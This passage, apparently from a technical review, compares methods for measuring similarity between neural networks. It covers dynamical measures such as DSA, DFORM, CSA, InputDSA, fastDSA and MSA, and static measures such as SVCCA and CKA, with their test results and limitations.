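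Each comparison was with the flattest ring. In the preprint, Ostrow and colleagues give a standard deviation of 0.0175 for DSA and 0.13 for Procrustes distance. The DSA figure covers all trials and all values of β, whereas the Procrustes figure covers trials at a single value. Including all values of β would normally increase the spread, yet DSA still varied far less. A small standard deviation doesn't show that the distances were small, but the published version instead gives the range of DSA distances, which was 0.05 to 0.12.

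That seems to conflict with the angle-tracking pair, where a change of coordinates produced an angle of 0.22. The bending probably changed mostly how strong each frequency was, and whitening removes differences in strength. But in the angle-tracking pair, each network had a frequency that the other lacked completely.

The last test changed the topology. Ostrow and colleagues removed neurons at one point on the ring, which broke it into a curved line. They measured the size of the cut by

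α = 1 − c/l,

where c is the number of neurons removed and l is how far each neuron's connections reach. At α = 1 the ring is whole, and at α = 0 no connection crosses the gap. They compared every network with the one at α = 0. The DSA distance stayed close to zero for most of the range and jumped almost to π/2 as α approached 1.

The jump came at an α of about 0.9, although strictly the ring is broken whenever α is below 1. Ostrow and colleagues had expected an early jump because the activity is noisy. Noise may carry the bump across a narrow gap, so that a slightly broken ring behaves like a whole one. DSA would then reflect how the network behaves rather than its exact topology, and that is probably more useful for most purposes.

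### Aligning the update rules directly

*DFORM* (Chen, Vedovati and colleagues, 2024) compares the networks' flow fields, also called vector fields, without any linear approximation of the dynamics. One network follows dx/dt = f(x) and the other dy/dt = g(y). DFORM trains a separate neural network to act as an invertible change of coordinates φ, which maps each state x of the first network to a state φ(x) of the second.

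The change of coordinates also turns the arrow f(x) into J(x)f(x), where J(x) is the Jacobian of φ. If φ is right, this arrow points the same way as g(φ(x)), the second network's own arrow at φ(x). Training adjusts φ to reduce the angle between the two arrows over many sampled states. The score, called orbital similarity, is the average cosine of that angle, so 1 means the two arrows point the same way at every sampled state.

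If φ is flexible enough, two networks can score as similar even when their dynamics differ. For example, if the first network has one fixed point and the second has three, φ can squeeze all of the first network's states into a small region around one of the three, where the arrows match. Chen and colleagues therefore calculate the score twice, sampling states from each network in turn, and keep the lower value. They also train a second map in the opposite direction and penalise the two maps if they don't undo each other.

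They checked the method on systems with known answers. For 32-dimensional linear systems, the score fell steadily as fewer eigenvalues had matching signs, which in continuous time separate growth from decay:

| Eigenvalues with the same sign | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.982 |
| 75% | 0.840 |
| 50% | 0.515 |
| 25% | 0.122 |
| 0% | −0.094 |

In another test, they compared 64-unit recurrent networks with rotated copies of themselves. The correct score is 1, but the mean was 0.925 and the lowest was 0.890, because training didn't find the perfect map. Linear systems in which a quarter of the eigenvalues had the wrong sign scored 0.840. A score in the high 0.8s is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline from similar networks.

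Chen and colleagues compared DFORM with SVCCA on a memory task. The network receives a location on a circle, holds it through a delay, and then outputs the location rotated according to a cue. Chen and colleagues trained ten networks that received the cue as an extra input, and ten in which the cue changed the recurrent weights. For SVCCA, they simulated each network 1,000 times and kept 95% of the variance.

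SVCCA clearly separated the two types. With DFORM, their vector fields looked similar during the response period, apart from a few networks. Most networks of both types had a ring-shaped region of slow movement that connected their stable fixed points. The number of fixed points varied, so many pairs can't be equivalent in the strict sense DFORM is based on. Chen and colleagues argue that the networks still work in much the same way, because noise spreads their states around similar rings.

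This is plausible, but nobody knows the correct answer for these networks, so the result shows that the two methods disree without showing which is right. The methods also measure different things. An input cue and a change in weights can produce similar vector fields, and DFORM compares only the fields, so it would be the wrong tool for asking whether a cue acts through a network's inputs or its recurrence, which Soldado-Magraner and colleagues asked about the monkeys.

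The 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues, which reworks DFORM, provides better evidence that the method can tell attractors apart. In a two-dimensional test, they compared two systems with a single stable state, two with several stable states, and a line attractor on the boundary between the two kinds. Similarity was almost perfect within each kind and much lower between them. The line attractor was fairly similar to both, as it should be, because a small change in its weights can turn it into either.

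The map φ is less informative than the score because many maps can work equally well. For dx/dt = −x and dy/dt = −y, both y = x and y = 2x match the two vector fields perfectly. Chen and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for any system, since moving every state along its trajectory for the same length of time leaves the vector field unchanged. A good φ therefore doesn't establish which state of one network corresponds to which state of the other.

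### What each method requires

| | DSA | DFORM |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Recorded activity | The equations of both networks |
| Number of units | Can differ | Must match, unless one system is a smaller template |
| Speed | Affects the distance | Ignored by default |
| Inputs | No separate term in the fitted rule | Constant, or constant in stretches |
| Main choices | Number of delays, rank | Which states to sample, number of restarts |

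DSA's main practical limit is the length of the recordings. The 750-millisecond dot display in the monkey experiment gives 75 time points when divided into 10-millisecond steps. The 75 delays used in the flip-flop test would therefore take up the whole trial and leave no next state to predict. Fewer delays are possible, but Nejatbakhsh and colleagues point out that the delay has to be long enough to capture nonlinear dynamics.

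Ostrow and colleagues suggest choosing the delays and the rank by how well the fitted operator predicts the next state. In ten of their flip-flop networks, prediction improved as they raised either setting and then levelled off, so the exact values made little difference. A higher rank also gives the operator more entries to estimate, reaching 10,000 at a rank of 100. Each comparison took between 30 seconds and a few minutes on one graphics processor.

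The important choice in using DFORM is where to sample. When Chen and colleagues sampled mostly around one fixed point of a nonlinear network, training sometimes found a map that matched the dynamics there but put the other fixed points in the wrong places. Keeping the best of five runs usually fixed this. For networks trained on a task or fitted to data, Chen and colleagues recommend sampling the states that the network reaches under noise. This keeps the score relevant to what the network does, but gives little weight to saddles that the network rarely visits, even though DFORM could examine them.

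Ignoring speed can also hide differences between networks. In one dimension, a network that forgets within a second and one that forgets over an hour can get a perfect score because their arrows point the same way. The 2025 version has an option to account for speed, which Chen and colleagues recommend for networks with slow regions or continuous attractors.

Researchers currently need to fit a model to a brain before they can apply DFORM. Chen and colleagues aligned 30 models of 100 brain regions, each fitted to scans of one person at rest, with a two-dimensional template that contains a limit cycle. Models with a stable limit cycle scored above about 0.8 and most of the others scored lower, in good agreement with simulations. But some models without one also scored high, and the alignment can't show whether a limit cycle in a model exists in the person's brain.

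## How far can a comparison of dynamics be trusted?

Ideally, DSA would give two networks a distance of zero if and only if they were conjugate. Godara and colleagues show that it can give zero to networks that aren't conjugate and a larger distance to networks that are. Conjugacy requires a relabelling of states, but DSA looks for a rotation or reflection that lines up the networks' fitted operators. It can therefore use rotations that don't correspond to any relabelling, and it can miss the many relabellings that don't correspond to a rotation.

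### Different systems with matching operators

A relabelling of states also determines how functions of one network's state become functions of the other's. For example, a function with the same value in every state keeps that value under any relabelling. Rotations and reflections don't have to keep constant functions constant. Godara and colleagues describe a reflection matrix that swaps a constant function with one that rises steadily with the state. DSA could use this matrix to align two operators, but no relabelling could produce it.

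The main counterexample involves two systems whose states are sequences that extend forever in both directions. Each entry is a random 0 or 1 in the first system, and a random 0, 1 or 2 in the second. In both, an update shifts the whole sequence by one place.

The Koopman operators of these two systems match perfectly. Every function of the state is a combination of simple functions that each depend on a few entries. After one update, a simple function of the third and fifth entries becomes a function of the fourth and sixth, then of the fifth and seventh, and so on. The operator leaves constants unchanged and moves all other simple functions along endless chains like this one. Both systems have infinitely many chains, so we can pair each chain in one system with a chain in the other.

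But the systems aren't conjugate, because a relabelling can't change how many states return to themselves after a given number of steps. The sequences that return to themselves after three steps are those that repeat one block of three entries, so the first system has 2³ = 8 of them and the second has 3³ = 27.

More data wouldn't help, since even the full operators match. But few trained networks resemble endless random sequences, and a simpler mistake seems more likely in practice. Suppose one network tracks a single angle a, which advances by s at each step, and its units are (cos 2a, sin 2a, cos 3a, sin 3a). Another network tracks two separate angles, b and c, which advance by 2s and 3s, and its units are (cos b, sin b, cos c, sin c).

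In both networks, each step rotates the first two units by 2s and the last two by 3s. If there is no noise and the starting angles cover all values evenly, the fitted operators are the same and the DSA distance is zero, with or without added delays. Yet the first network's states form a loop, which can store one number, while the second network's states form the surface of a doughnut, which can store two. DSA does not detect this difference because it compares only the operators, but a plot of the states would show it.

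### Equivalent systems with different operators

A relabelling corresponds to a rotation only if it preserves the weight that the comparison gives to each region of state space. Godara and colleagues point out that even h(x) = 2x fails this condition if a region's weight is its length, because h doubles every length.

The original version of DSA partly avoids this problem. Its whitening step weights states by how often they occur in the recordings, so the relabelling preserves the weights if the two networks visit corresponding states equally often. The full operators then differ only by a rotation. But DSA must use a finite operator, and as Chen and colleagues note, the DSA distance reflects conjugacy only if that operator captures the Koopman eigenvalues well.

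The two angle-tracking networks from earlier show how large the error can be when it doesn't. The rotation by s that they share cancels out in the comparison. The other rotations, by 2s and 3s, differ by an angle of s, which puts their eigenvalues 2 sin(s/2) apart on the unit circle. There is a pair of such eigenvalues in each network, so the distance is

d = √2 × 2 sin(s/2).

The distance is 0.14 if the angle advances by 0.1 radians per step and 1.36 if it advances by 1 radian. It should be zero in both cases, because the networks are conjugate at either speed. A researcher could cause this tenfold increase by keeping only every tenth time step of the same recordings. The formula holds up to 60 degrees per step, after which the distance falls. The distance reaches zero at 72 degrees, because turning by 3 × 72 = 216 degrees in one direction is the same as turning by 2 × 72 = 144 degrees in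 the other.

The ring test that DSA passed doesn't rule out this problem. On the test's angular scale, the angle-tracking pair would score 0.69 at 1 radian per step but only 0.07 at 0.1 radians per step, within the range of scores for the bent rings. If the bump of activity moved slowly enough between time steps, DSA could have passed even with some frequencies mismatched. A harder version would use a faster bump and completely remove some frequencies from one of the rings.

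### Searching only through relabellings

Godara and colleagues propose an alternative called Conjugacy-based Similarity Analysis (CSA). It starts with a family of candidate relabellings h_θ, where θ is an adjustable parameter. For each candidate, a regression finds the matrix P that best predicts the second system's functions at h_θ(x) from the first system's functions at x. If F and G are the fitted operators and the candidate is correct, applying F and then P should give the same result as applying P and then G. The CSA distance is therefore the smallest value of

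‖PF − GP‖ / ‖P‖

over all the candidates. P doesn't have to be a rotation, or even square.

They first tested CSA on the logistic map, x(t+1) = kx(t)(1 − x(t)), which settles to a fixed point at k = 2 and is chaotic at k = 4. As a reference, they measured the distances between all pairs of systems for ten values of k, describing every system with the same set of functions. Then they described one system in each pair with sines and cosines and the other with polynomials. The systems hadn't changed, so the pattern of distances should have stayed the same. The correlation between the new distances and the reference was 0.977 for CSA and 0.671 for DSA.

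A second test kept the functions the same and relabelled the states of one system with x + θ sin(πx). As θ increased to 0.3, DSA's correlation with the reference fell below 0.5, while CSA's stayed close to 1. CSA also recovered θ fairly accurately.

Delay embedding can lead DSA to describe two networks with different functions, even when nobody deliberately chooses sines for one and polynomials for the other, because DSA selects the main directions separately for each network. Godara and colleagues tested this with a system whose distance from 0.5 shrinks by a constant factor, either 0.5 or 0.8, at each step. They compared it with relabelled copies of itself, using 100 delays and a rank of 20. The CSA distance never exceeded about 0.08. The DSA distance, which they divided by the square root of the rank, rose to between 0.5 and 0.8 for the more strongly relabelled copies.

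The cause seems to be the same as in the angle-tracking pair. Apart from a constant, the delays of the original system contain a single function, which shrinks by the factor r at each step. The relabelled copy is nonlinear, so its delays also contain functions that shrink faster, for example by r³. The DSA in this test also left out whitening, which may have affected the size of the distances. Whitening couldn't have made them zero, though, because it doesn't change the operators' eigenvalues.

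CSA had a big advantage in all these tests, because the family of candidates always included the true relabelling. In the delay test, it also used the known update rules to calculate the functions at new points. Every system had only one variable, whereas for a network with 50 units, researchers would have to search a far larger family, perhaps with an invertible neural network. DFORM already does this, and it couldn't fully recover even a simple rotation of 64 units.

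The choice of the family of relabellings also determines which systems count as the same. If the family included every continuous relabelling, CSA would have to treat shrinking by 0.5 and shrinking by 0.8 as equivalent, since the two are conjugate. This would make it poorly suited to studying how quickly networks forget. Godara and colleagues say they wanted to isolate the mathematical problem rather than offer a finished tool, and their experiments support that more modest aim.

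In *A Data-Driven Koopman-Behavioral Distance for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Sutavani and Vaidya (2026) compare systems without fitting an operator. They describe short stretches of trajectory with a chosen set of functions and measure the distance between the spaces that these stretches span. They prove that a nonlinear change of coordinates leaves this distance unchanged if the functions are transformed to match, but this requires knowing the change of coordinates. A more useful result limits the error in the distance when a linear rule advances the functions only approximately. This error is small if the rule's own error is small compared with the gap between the singular values that the method keeps and those it drops. They tested the method on a two-variable system and a simulated drone, but not on neural networks.

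### Does DSA work on trained networks?

Counterexamples don't show how often DSA goes wrong in practice. *Dynamical Similarity Analysis Can Identify Compositional Dynamics Developing in RNNs* (Guilhot, Wójcik and colleagues, 2024) compares DSA with CKA and Procrustes distance, but not with SVCCA, on problems where the right answer is predictable.

They began with the Lorenz system, a standard three-variable chaotic model. They added separate random noise to two copies of the same trajectory and then halved the noise twice. A measure insensitive to noise should barely change. DSA changed by 0.017, Procrustes distance by 0.039 and CKA by 0.045. Next, they mixed a second trajectory into one copy and reduced its share in the same way, so the dissimilarity should fall linearly. A linear fit explained 99% of the variation for DSA, 97% for Procrustes distance and 96% for CKA.

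Guilhot and colleagues describe DSA's advantage as very slight, and their tests may overstate it. They chose DSA's number of delays and the spacing between them to do well on these tests, while the other two measures had nothing to tune. DSA's distances were also the furthest from zero when the two copies were nearly identical.

The results on trained networks were much clearer. In the main task, a network received two noisy signals and had to choose the weaker one after a delay. Guilhot and colleagues also created simpler tasks from its parts: choosing the stronger signal, choosing the weaker signal, and choosing the stronger signal after a delay. Laura Driscoll and colleagues had found that recurrent networks reuse the dynamics they learn on simpler tasks when they learn a combination. So if a network was trained on all the simpler tasks and its recurrent weights were then fixed, it should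 end up more like a network trained directly on the main task than if it had been trained on only some of them. Untrained networks should be the least similar.

Only DSA produced this order. The median DSA distance from the fully pretrained networks was 0.27 to networks trained directly on the main task, 0.34 to partly pretrained ones and 0.60 to untrained ones. CKA and Procrustes distance showed no significant difference even between trained and untrained networks. This resembles the control in the 2019 survey, where SVCCA grouped trained networks with untrained ones.

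The evidence for a difference between trained and untrained networks is stronger than the evidence for a difference between fully and partially pretrained ones. When Guilhot and colleagues split the results by architecture, the latter difference was only just significant in gated networks (p = 0.046) and not significant in simpler ones (p = 0.22). They also analysed only the 200 steps in which the signals were present, so the comparison left out the waiting period, when the network had to remember its answer. With 33 delays spaced six steps apart, each row of delayed activity covered 193 of those steps, so the fit had only about eight starting points in each trial.

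Guilhot and colleagues then checked whether networks with similar dynamics also performed similarly. Pairs with a larger DSA distance tended to differ more in accuracy, but DSA distance explained only about 12% of the variation. CKA and Procrustes distance each explained about 1%, and pairs that were less similar by these measures tended to differ less in accuracy, the opposite of what would be expected. Accuracy is a crude measure of the computation, because Qian and Pehlevan's networks performed the same tasks well with very different mechanisms.

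### The Mamba result

Guilhot and colleagues ran the same experiment on Mamba, a type of state-space model. Like other recurrent networks, Mamba has a hidden state. Its update is linear in that state, but the coefficients depend on the current input. This time, untrained and fully pretrained models did not differ significantly in their DSA distance from models trained on the main task (p = 0.75), though the difference was highly significant when measured with CKA and Procrustes distance (p of about 10⁻²⁶).

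Guilhot and colleagues suggest that Mamba works like a reservoir network here. A reservoir network has fixed, random recurrent weights and learns only how to read out its state. Mamba's initial dynamics could be rich enough that a simple task doesn't require them to change. The researchers call this analysis exploratory and say it needs confirmation.

However, CKA and Procrustes distance suggest that the hidden states of trained models differ from those of untrained ones, which wouldn't happen if training changed only the readout. Training might also have changed how inputs enter the state, or stretched and mixed the state in ways that DSA doesn't detect. Either could happen with little change to the recurrent dynamics.

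Another group of models learned the main task by changing only their input weights, so their recurrent weights kept their random starting values, like those of the untrained models. DSA still separated them from the untrained models very clearly (p of about 10⁻¹⁷), so it must have been responding to the effects of the input weights. In Mamba, the input also affects how fast the state decays, so this may partly be a real difference in recurrence. DSA can't distinguish such a difference from the other effects of the input, because its fitted rule has no separate term for inputs.

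### Inputs mistaken for recurrence

Of the two one-unit systems that both passed through 0, 1, 2 and 3, one kept its whole state at each step and the other kept half. If we fit a single factor to the states alone, we get 1.6 for both, as though each grew by 60% per step. If we include the inputs in the regression, we get the correct factors of 1 and 0.5.

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, extend DSA in this way. They fit

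h(t+1) = A h(t) + B u(t),

where u(t) is the input, A describes the recurrence and B describes how inputs enter. With delays or other added functions, h can again stand for more than the recorded activity. To compare two systems, InputDSA lines up B, AB, A²B and so on, which are the effects of an input pulse after one step, two steps, three steps and so on. For the one-unit systems, these are 1, 1, 1 and 1, 0.5, 0.25, as in the earlier perturbation experiment. This alignment has a direct solution, so it doesn't need the slow search that DSA uses. Researchers can also compare A and B separately.

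Adding u(t) to an ordinary regression isn't enough when some neurons are missing from the recording. An input may reach a missing neuron first and affect the recorded ones several steps later, and the regression then does not separate the effect of the input from the network's own dynamics. InputDSA instead uses a technique from control engineering. It first predicts future activity from past activity and inputs, which also removes some of the noise, and then estimates A and B.

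Huang and colleagues tested this on simulated networks with 20 variables, of which they recorded only two. They combined two versions of the recurrence with two versions of the input weights to make four systems. Silhouette scores measured how well each method grouped the systems by their true recurrence or true input weights:

| Method | Recurrence | Input weights |
|---|---|---|
| DSA | 0.60 | Not estimated |
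| Ordinary regression with inputs | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| InputDSA's recommended method | 0.94 | 0.83 |

These figures come from one example, but the recommended method was consistently the best over 100 repetitions. DSA could separate the systems by recurrence to some extent, even though it ignored the inputs.

InputDSA needs either the true inputs or a good substitute. In an animal experiment, the substitute might be the stimulus or the animal's movements. Huang and colleagues found that a substitute can work well if it is similar enough to the true input, but researchers usually can't check this in a brain. The method also might not settle cases like the monkey recordings of Soldado-Magraner and colleagues, where the inputs were unknown.

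InputDSA's recommended method can also fail. Mai and Clarke (2026), in *Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA*, used it to study 100 reservoir networks that controlled simulated robots. The method gave distances above a million, apparently because the calculation involved matrices that were almost impossible to invert. They switched to ordinary regression, which was more defensible here than in a brain recording because they could observe each reservoir's whole state.

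On a swimming task, the ten best reservoirs had similar dynamics, while the ten worst differed widely. Huang and colleagues had found the same pattern in recurrent networks that learned by trial and error. Mai and Clarke take this as evidence that the task forces successful networks towards a shared solution. In their experiment, though, training never changed the recurrent weights. The reservoirs are nonlinear, so the best-fitting A depends on which states they visit. Robots that swim well probably send their reservoirs similar inputs, which could make the fitted dynamics more alike. Mai and Clarke also trained each reservoir only once, so chance may have affected which ones did best.

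Across all 4,950 pairs of reservoirs, differences in eight measures of connectivity had almost no correlation with differences in performance.

### Choosing the rank and saving time

DSA's fitted operator can miss part of the dynamics if its rank is too low, and can include noise if its rank is too high. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (Behrad, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) introduces fastDSA, which chooses the rank automatically. It uses a result about random matrices to estimate how large singular values could be from noise alone, and keeps only the directions whose singular values are larger than that.

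To test the threshold, Behrad and colleagues spread the three variables of the Lorenz system across 128 simulated measurements. With moderate noise, the method correctly found a rank of 3. On delayed activity, it chose a rank close to the point where adding directions stopped improving the predictions much.

The chosen rank still depends on how noisy the recording is. In a test on rings and broken rings, it was 156 with very little noise and 29 with a lot. FastDSA also chooses the rank separately for each pair of networks, using the larger of their two estimates, so some distances in a large survey could come from much bigger operators than others. The Frobenius distance adds up differences over the whole operator, so these distances wouldn't be on quite the same scale. Using one rank for the whole survey would avoid this.

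FastDSA also speeds up the search for the best rotation. The original method forces its candidate matrix to be an exact rotation or reflection after every adjustment, which takes time. Behrad and colleagues tried three alternatives on pairs of matrices whose correct distance was zero. One, the Landing algorithm, was faster than the original method and found distances close to zero more often. Another was slower than the original on large matrices. But all the test matrices were symmetric, so none of them could represent an oscillation or the temporary amplification found in some memory networks.

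FastDSA was about 15 times faster than DSA on the ring tests and about 100 times faster in one comparison, with similar results. The speedup matters for surveys because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of networks. Comparing 240 networks takes 28,680 comparisons, or about ten days at 30 seconds each. A 15-fold speedup reduces this to 16 hours. For the 2,880 flip-flop networks in the 2019 survey, it would reduce the time from almost four years to about three months. But fastDSA minimises the same distance as DSA, so Godara and colleagues' objections apply to it too.

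Faster comparisons also make it easier to compute baselines. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) compares DSA distances with a baseline that shuffles the time steps of one recording. This tests whether two systems match better than they would without temporal order, but two unrelated networks could pass the test if their activity changes smoothly. Comparing separately trained networks, or two halves of one network's recordings, gives a better idea of what counts as a small distance.

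Some networks may have no single suitable setting. *KoopSTD* argues that existing methods of this kind can struggle with systems that combine fast and slow changes, and it separates the timescales before comparing the systems.

### Should a comparison ignore geometry?

Behrad and colleagues also report, as a strength of fastDSA, that it could distinguish two systems with identical eigenvalues but different eigenvectors. A faster method that mainly compares eigenvalues struggled to do so. But two linear systems with the same eigenvalues are always conjugate if no eigenvalue is repeated, so separating such a pair would be a mistake by Godara and colleagues' standard.

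Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, argue that conjugacy ignores some geometry that is important to the computation. Suppose two networks each store two angles, b and c. The first has units (cos b, sin b, cos c, sin c), and the second has units (cos b, sin b, 2 cos c, 2 sin c). The networks are conjugate, and without noise their SVCCA score is 1 and their DSA distance is 0. But if every unit has the same amount of noise, the second network stores c twice as precisely as the first.

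Their method, metric similarity analysis (MSA), measures how strongly a network's state responds to small changes in the variables that describe its input. If J is the matrix of these responses, the relevant quantity is G = JᵀJ. MSA works out how much more one network stretches each direction than the other does, then compares the smallest and largest ratios:

1 − √(smallest ratio / largest ratio).

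It averages this value over all inputs. The ratios use squared lengths, so they are 1 and 4 for the two networks above, and the distance is 0.5. If one network doubled all its activity, the distance would be 0. Unlike Procrustes distance, MSA also ignores how the states curve through activation space, so rolling up a flat sheet of states doesn't change the distance.

Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino trained ordinary recurrent networks and state-space models to remember two angles and reproduce them after a delay. In the recurrent networks, the geometry of the stored angles stayed much the same throughout the delay, but in the state-space models it kept changing. This may be because linear dynamics can't form an attractor shaped like a ring or a doughnut, so the state-space models may have to keep their memory in a changing pattern.

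The comparison of recurrent networks with state-space models treated time as another input variable, so MSA also reflected how the states changed over time. MSA separated the two architectures, and it separated trained models from untrained ones. Representational similarity analysis, a static method closely related to CKA, rated the trained recurrent network equally similar to trained and untrained state-space models. DSA rated untrained recurrent networks the most similar to trained state-space models.

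That last result may be correct, though it looks strange. A recurrent network with random weights is unlikely to have a doughnut-shaped attractor, and a linear state-space model can't have one, so the dynamics of these two could be more alike than those of two trained models. MSA's grouping is more intuitive here, but this doesn't show that MSA identifies the mechanism better.

MSA also can't distinguish between networks when the input has only one variable, such as a single remembered angle, and time isn't included. There is then only one direction to stretch, so the smallest and largest ratios are the same and the distance is always zero. MSA requires the function the network computes and a good description of its possible inputs. For a brain, researchers would first have to fit a model to the recordings, usually with densely sampled inputs, whereas CKA can work with sparse samples.

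## What does static comparison tell us about feedforward networks?

Static comparison suits feedforward networks better than recurrent ones because it ignores the order of activations in time, and a feedforward network's activations have no such order. Each input produces one activation vector in each layer. If researchers show two image classifiers the same 10,000 images and record one layer of each, they get two matrices with one row per image. The order of the rows depends only on how they stored the images, so it shouldn't affect the score.

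Ignoring linear changes of basis is also easier to justify in feedforward networks, because the next layer's weights can undo them. Ignoring every continuous, reversible relabelling, as topological conjugacy does, would be too permissive. Conjugacy is demanding only because the same relabelling has to work at every step of a repeated rule. A single layer has no repeated rule, so any two layers that each give every test image a distinct response would count as equivalent, even if one of them only copied the pixels. Kornblith and colleagues similarly reject mutual information as a similarity measure because it is the same for every pair of layers in a network whose layers are all reversible. Ignoring only linear changes is a compromise that preserves whether a single weighted sum of a layer's responses can separate cats from dogs.

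Kornblith and colleagues think even this ignores too much, because training depends on scale. In a linear network, gradient descent learns first along the directions in which the inputs vary most. Networks trained from different random weights also end up with similar high-variance directions, and style-transfer programs rely on distances between images in activation space. Kornblith and colleagues therefore prefer CKA, which is sensitive to unequal stretching.

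A similarity score for one layer still doesn't measure how the network computes the next. But if two networks match perfectly at two successive layers, the maps between those layers must correspond on the test images, for the same reason as in perfectly matched recurrent networks.

A match also doesn't show which information the network uses. Suppose two networks each have one hidden unit for an object's shape and one for its colour. The first network's output depends only on the shape unit, and the second's only on the colour unit. Their hidden layers have an SVCCA score of 1, although the networks classify objects by different properties. To find out whether a network uses a piece of information, researchers have to remove it and see whether the output changes.

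### Early findings

Raghu and colleagues ran a test of this kind when they introduced SVCCA. They trained two convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They used SVCCA to find directions the two networks shared, then projected a layer's activity onto the top few without retraining. In a layer of 512 units, 25 directions gave nearly the same accuracy as all 512 units. They needed far more units to reach that accuracy when they kept random units or the most active ones.

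Later work suggests that the number 25 depends partly on the task. Kornblith and colleagues found that two networks trained on CIFAR-10 shared about ten dimensions in their last hidden layer, the same as the number of classes. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, got a less favourable result with BERT, a language model. They deleted the lowest-variance directions in its last layer and trained a simple classifier on the rest to judge whether film reviews were positive. Deleting 97% of the directions, leaving about 23 of 768, reduced accuracy from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. The tests also differ in that BERT had not been trained to judge reviews and Ding and colleagues ranked directions by variance alone.

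Raghu and colleagues compared layers during training with their final versions and found that the layers settled in order from the input upward, except for the very top ones. Morcos and colleagues later saw the same order in recurrent networks.

However, a layer near the input can score highly for a reason unrelated to learning. Suppose a layer has 64 units, each a weighted sum of the same 27 pixel values. Before any nonlinearity, the units span the same 27-dimensional space for almost any weights, so plain CCA gives a perfect score between the trained layer and its untrained version. Nonlinearities weaken this effect but may not remove it. Raghu and colleagues give better evidence that lower layers can stop learning early. They stopped updating those layers partway through training, which saved computation and slightly improved accuracy on new images.

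Morcos and colleagues looked at the individual correlations instead of their average and found that many kept changing long after the network's accuracy had levelled off. The 100 directions that stabilised early stayed stable, while the 100 least stable kept drifting. An average over all directions can therefore make a layer look as if it is still learning when the only directions still changing hardly affect its accuracy. For this reason, Morcos and colleagues replaced the plain average with projection-weighted CCA.

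They used this measure to compare networks that generalise with networks that memorise. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and five with randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise. In the early layers, all the networks were about equally similar. In later layers, the networks trained on correct labels were much more similar to one another than the memorising networks were. The memorising networks were no more similar to one another than to the generalising ones, even though all five had learned the same shuffled labels.

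*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a larger benchmark of six tests for 24 similarity measures, gives partial support. In one test, groups of networks are trained with different shares of random labels, and a measure scores 1 if it always rates networks as more similar within a group than between groups. On ResNet18, an image classifier, SVCCA scored 1.00 and projection-weighted CCA 0.81, but on BERT they scored only 0.64 and 0.27. A high score requires memorising networks to resemble one another, which Morcos and colleagues did not find, so a low score for projection-weighted CCA partly agrees with their result.

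Morcos and colleagues trained groups of networks with more and more filters per layer and found a correlation of −0.96 between CCA distance and test accuracy. Wider networks were more similar to one another and also more accurate. The team suggested that researchers might predict accuracy from similarity on the training data, without setting aside images for testing. But both similarity and accuracy changed with width, so the correlation doesn't show that similarity predicts accuracy among networks of the same size.

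Kornblith and colleagues confirmed with CKA that wider networks learn more similar representations. The link to accuracy looks much weaker when width is fixed. In the ReSi benchmark, Klabunde and colleagues trained ten networks that differed only in their random seed, and checked whether pairs with a larger gap in accuracy were less similar. The correlation for SVCCA was 0.29 on ResNet18 and −0.08 on BERT, and for projection-weighted CCA it was −0.02 and −0.33. They didn't test whether a more similar group of networks is more accurate on average, so these results don't refute the original one, but they give little reason to use similarity in place of a test set.

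Another experiment by Morcos and colleagues links similarity to function more directly. They compared 200 networks trained with different learning rates and found five clusters. These almost perfectly matched the clusters from an earlier study that had measured how well each network kept performing as researchers removed its units. The static comparison therefore agreed with a causal test that used none of the same calculations.

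### Finding the corresponding layer

Kornblith and colleagues proposed a simple check. If two networks have the same architecture and differ only in their random starting weights, the third layer of one should resemble the third layer of the other more than any other layer. They trained ten convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and counted how often each measure picked the right layer:

| Measure | Correct layer |
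|---|---|
| CCA, average correlation | 1.4% |
| SVCCA, average correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, average squared correlation | 15.1% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| CKA | 99.3% |

Guessing among nine layers would be right 11% of the time, so SVCCA did about as well as chance. Changing the variance threshold didn't help. CKA found the expected layer 99.3% of the time, which could hardly have happened if the networks divided up the work so differently that corresponding layers weren't the most similar.

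Part of the problem with CCA may be too few samples. The first layers in these networks have 16 filters. If every filter counts as a separate unit at each of 32 × 32 positions, a layer has 16,384 units, and the training set has only 50,000 images. Chance correlations would then be largest in the early layers. Ding and colleagues suggest that random starting weights also contribute, because they mostly affect the low-variance directions, which CCA weights as heavily as the rest. Two layers of the same network share these accidental details, which differ between corresponding layers of different networks. This would affect SVCCA too.

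In two separately trained copies of BERT, the seventh layers were further apart under projection-weighted CCA than the seventh layer was from any other layer in its own network. CKA could distinguish one copy's seventh layer from the other copy's fourth or tenth layer.

SVCCA did better when Kornblith and colleagues repeated their check on transformers trained to translate English into German. They recorded 75,804 tokens, and all twelve sublayers had the same width. SVCCA found the right sublayer between 76% and 91% of the time, depending on where in the sublayer they recorded and how they averaged the correlations. CKA's range was 74% to 96%, and guessing would be right 8% of the time. So the check is strong evidence against SVCCA for convolutional networks of this kind, but not for feedforward networks in general.

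Researchers have also used CKA to find a fault in a network, then confirmed it independently. In one series of plain convolutional networks, accuracy rose from 93.9% with 10 layers to 94.8% with 18, then fell to 91.3% with 66. CKA showed that more than half of the layers in the deepest network were very similar to the last one. Kornblith and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on each layer and found that accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network, so the remaining layers were adding almost nothing.

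### Do the scores track function?

A measure can pass the layer check and still fail to detect changes that matter. When Ding and colleagues deleted directions from BERT's last layer, the CKA distance from the original stayed smaller than the distance between two separately trained copies until they had deleted 97% of the directions. Procrustes distance reached the equivalent point at about 85%, and projection-weighted CCA at about 55%.

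CKA depends mostly on the highest-variance directions because its formula squares the variances. If a layer has one direction of variance 10 and ten directions of variance 1, deleting the ten small ones removes half of the total variance, but CKA between the original and reduced layers is still √(100/110), or about 0.95.

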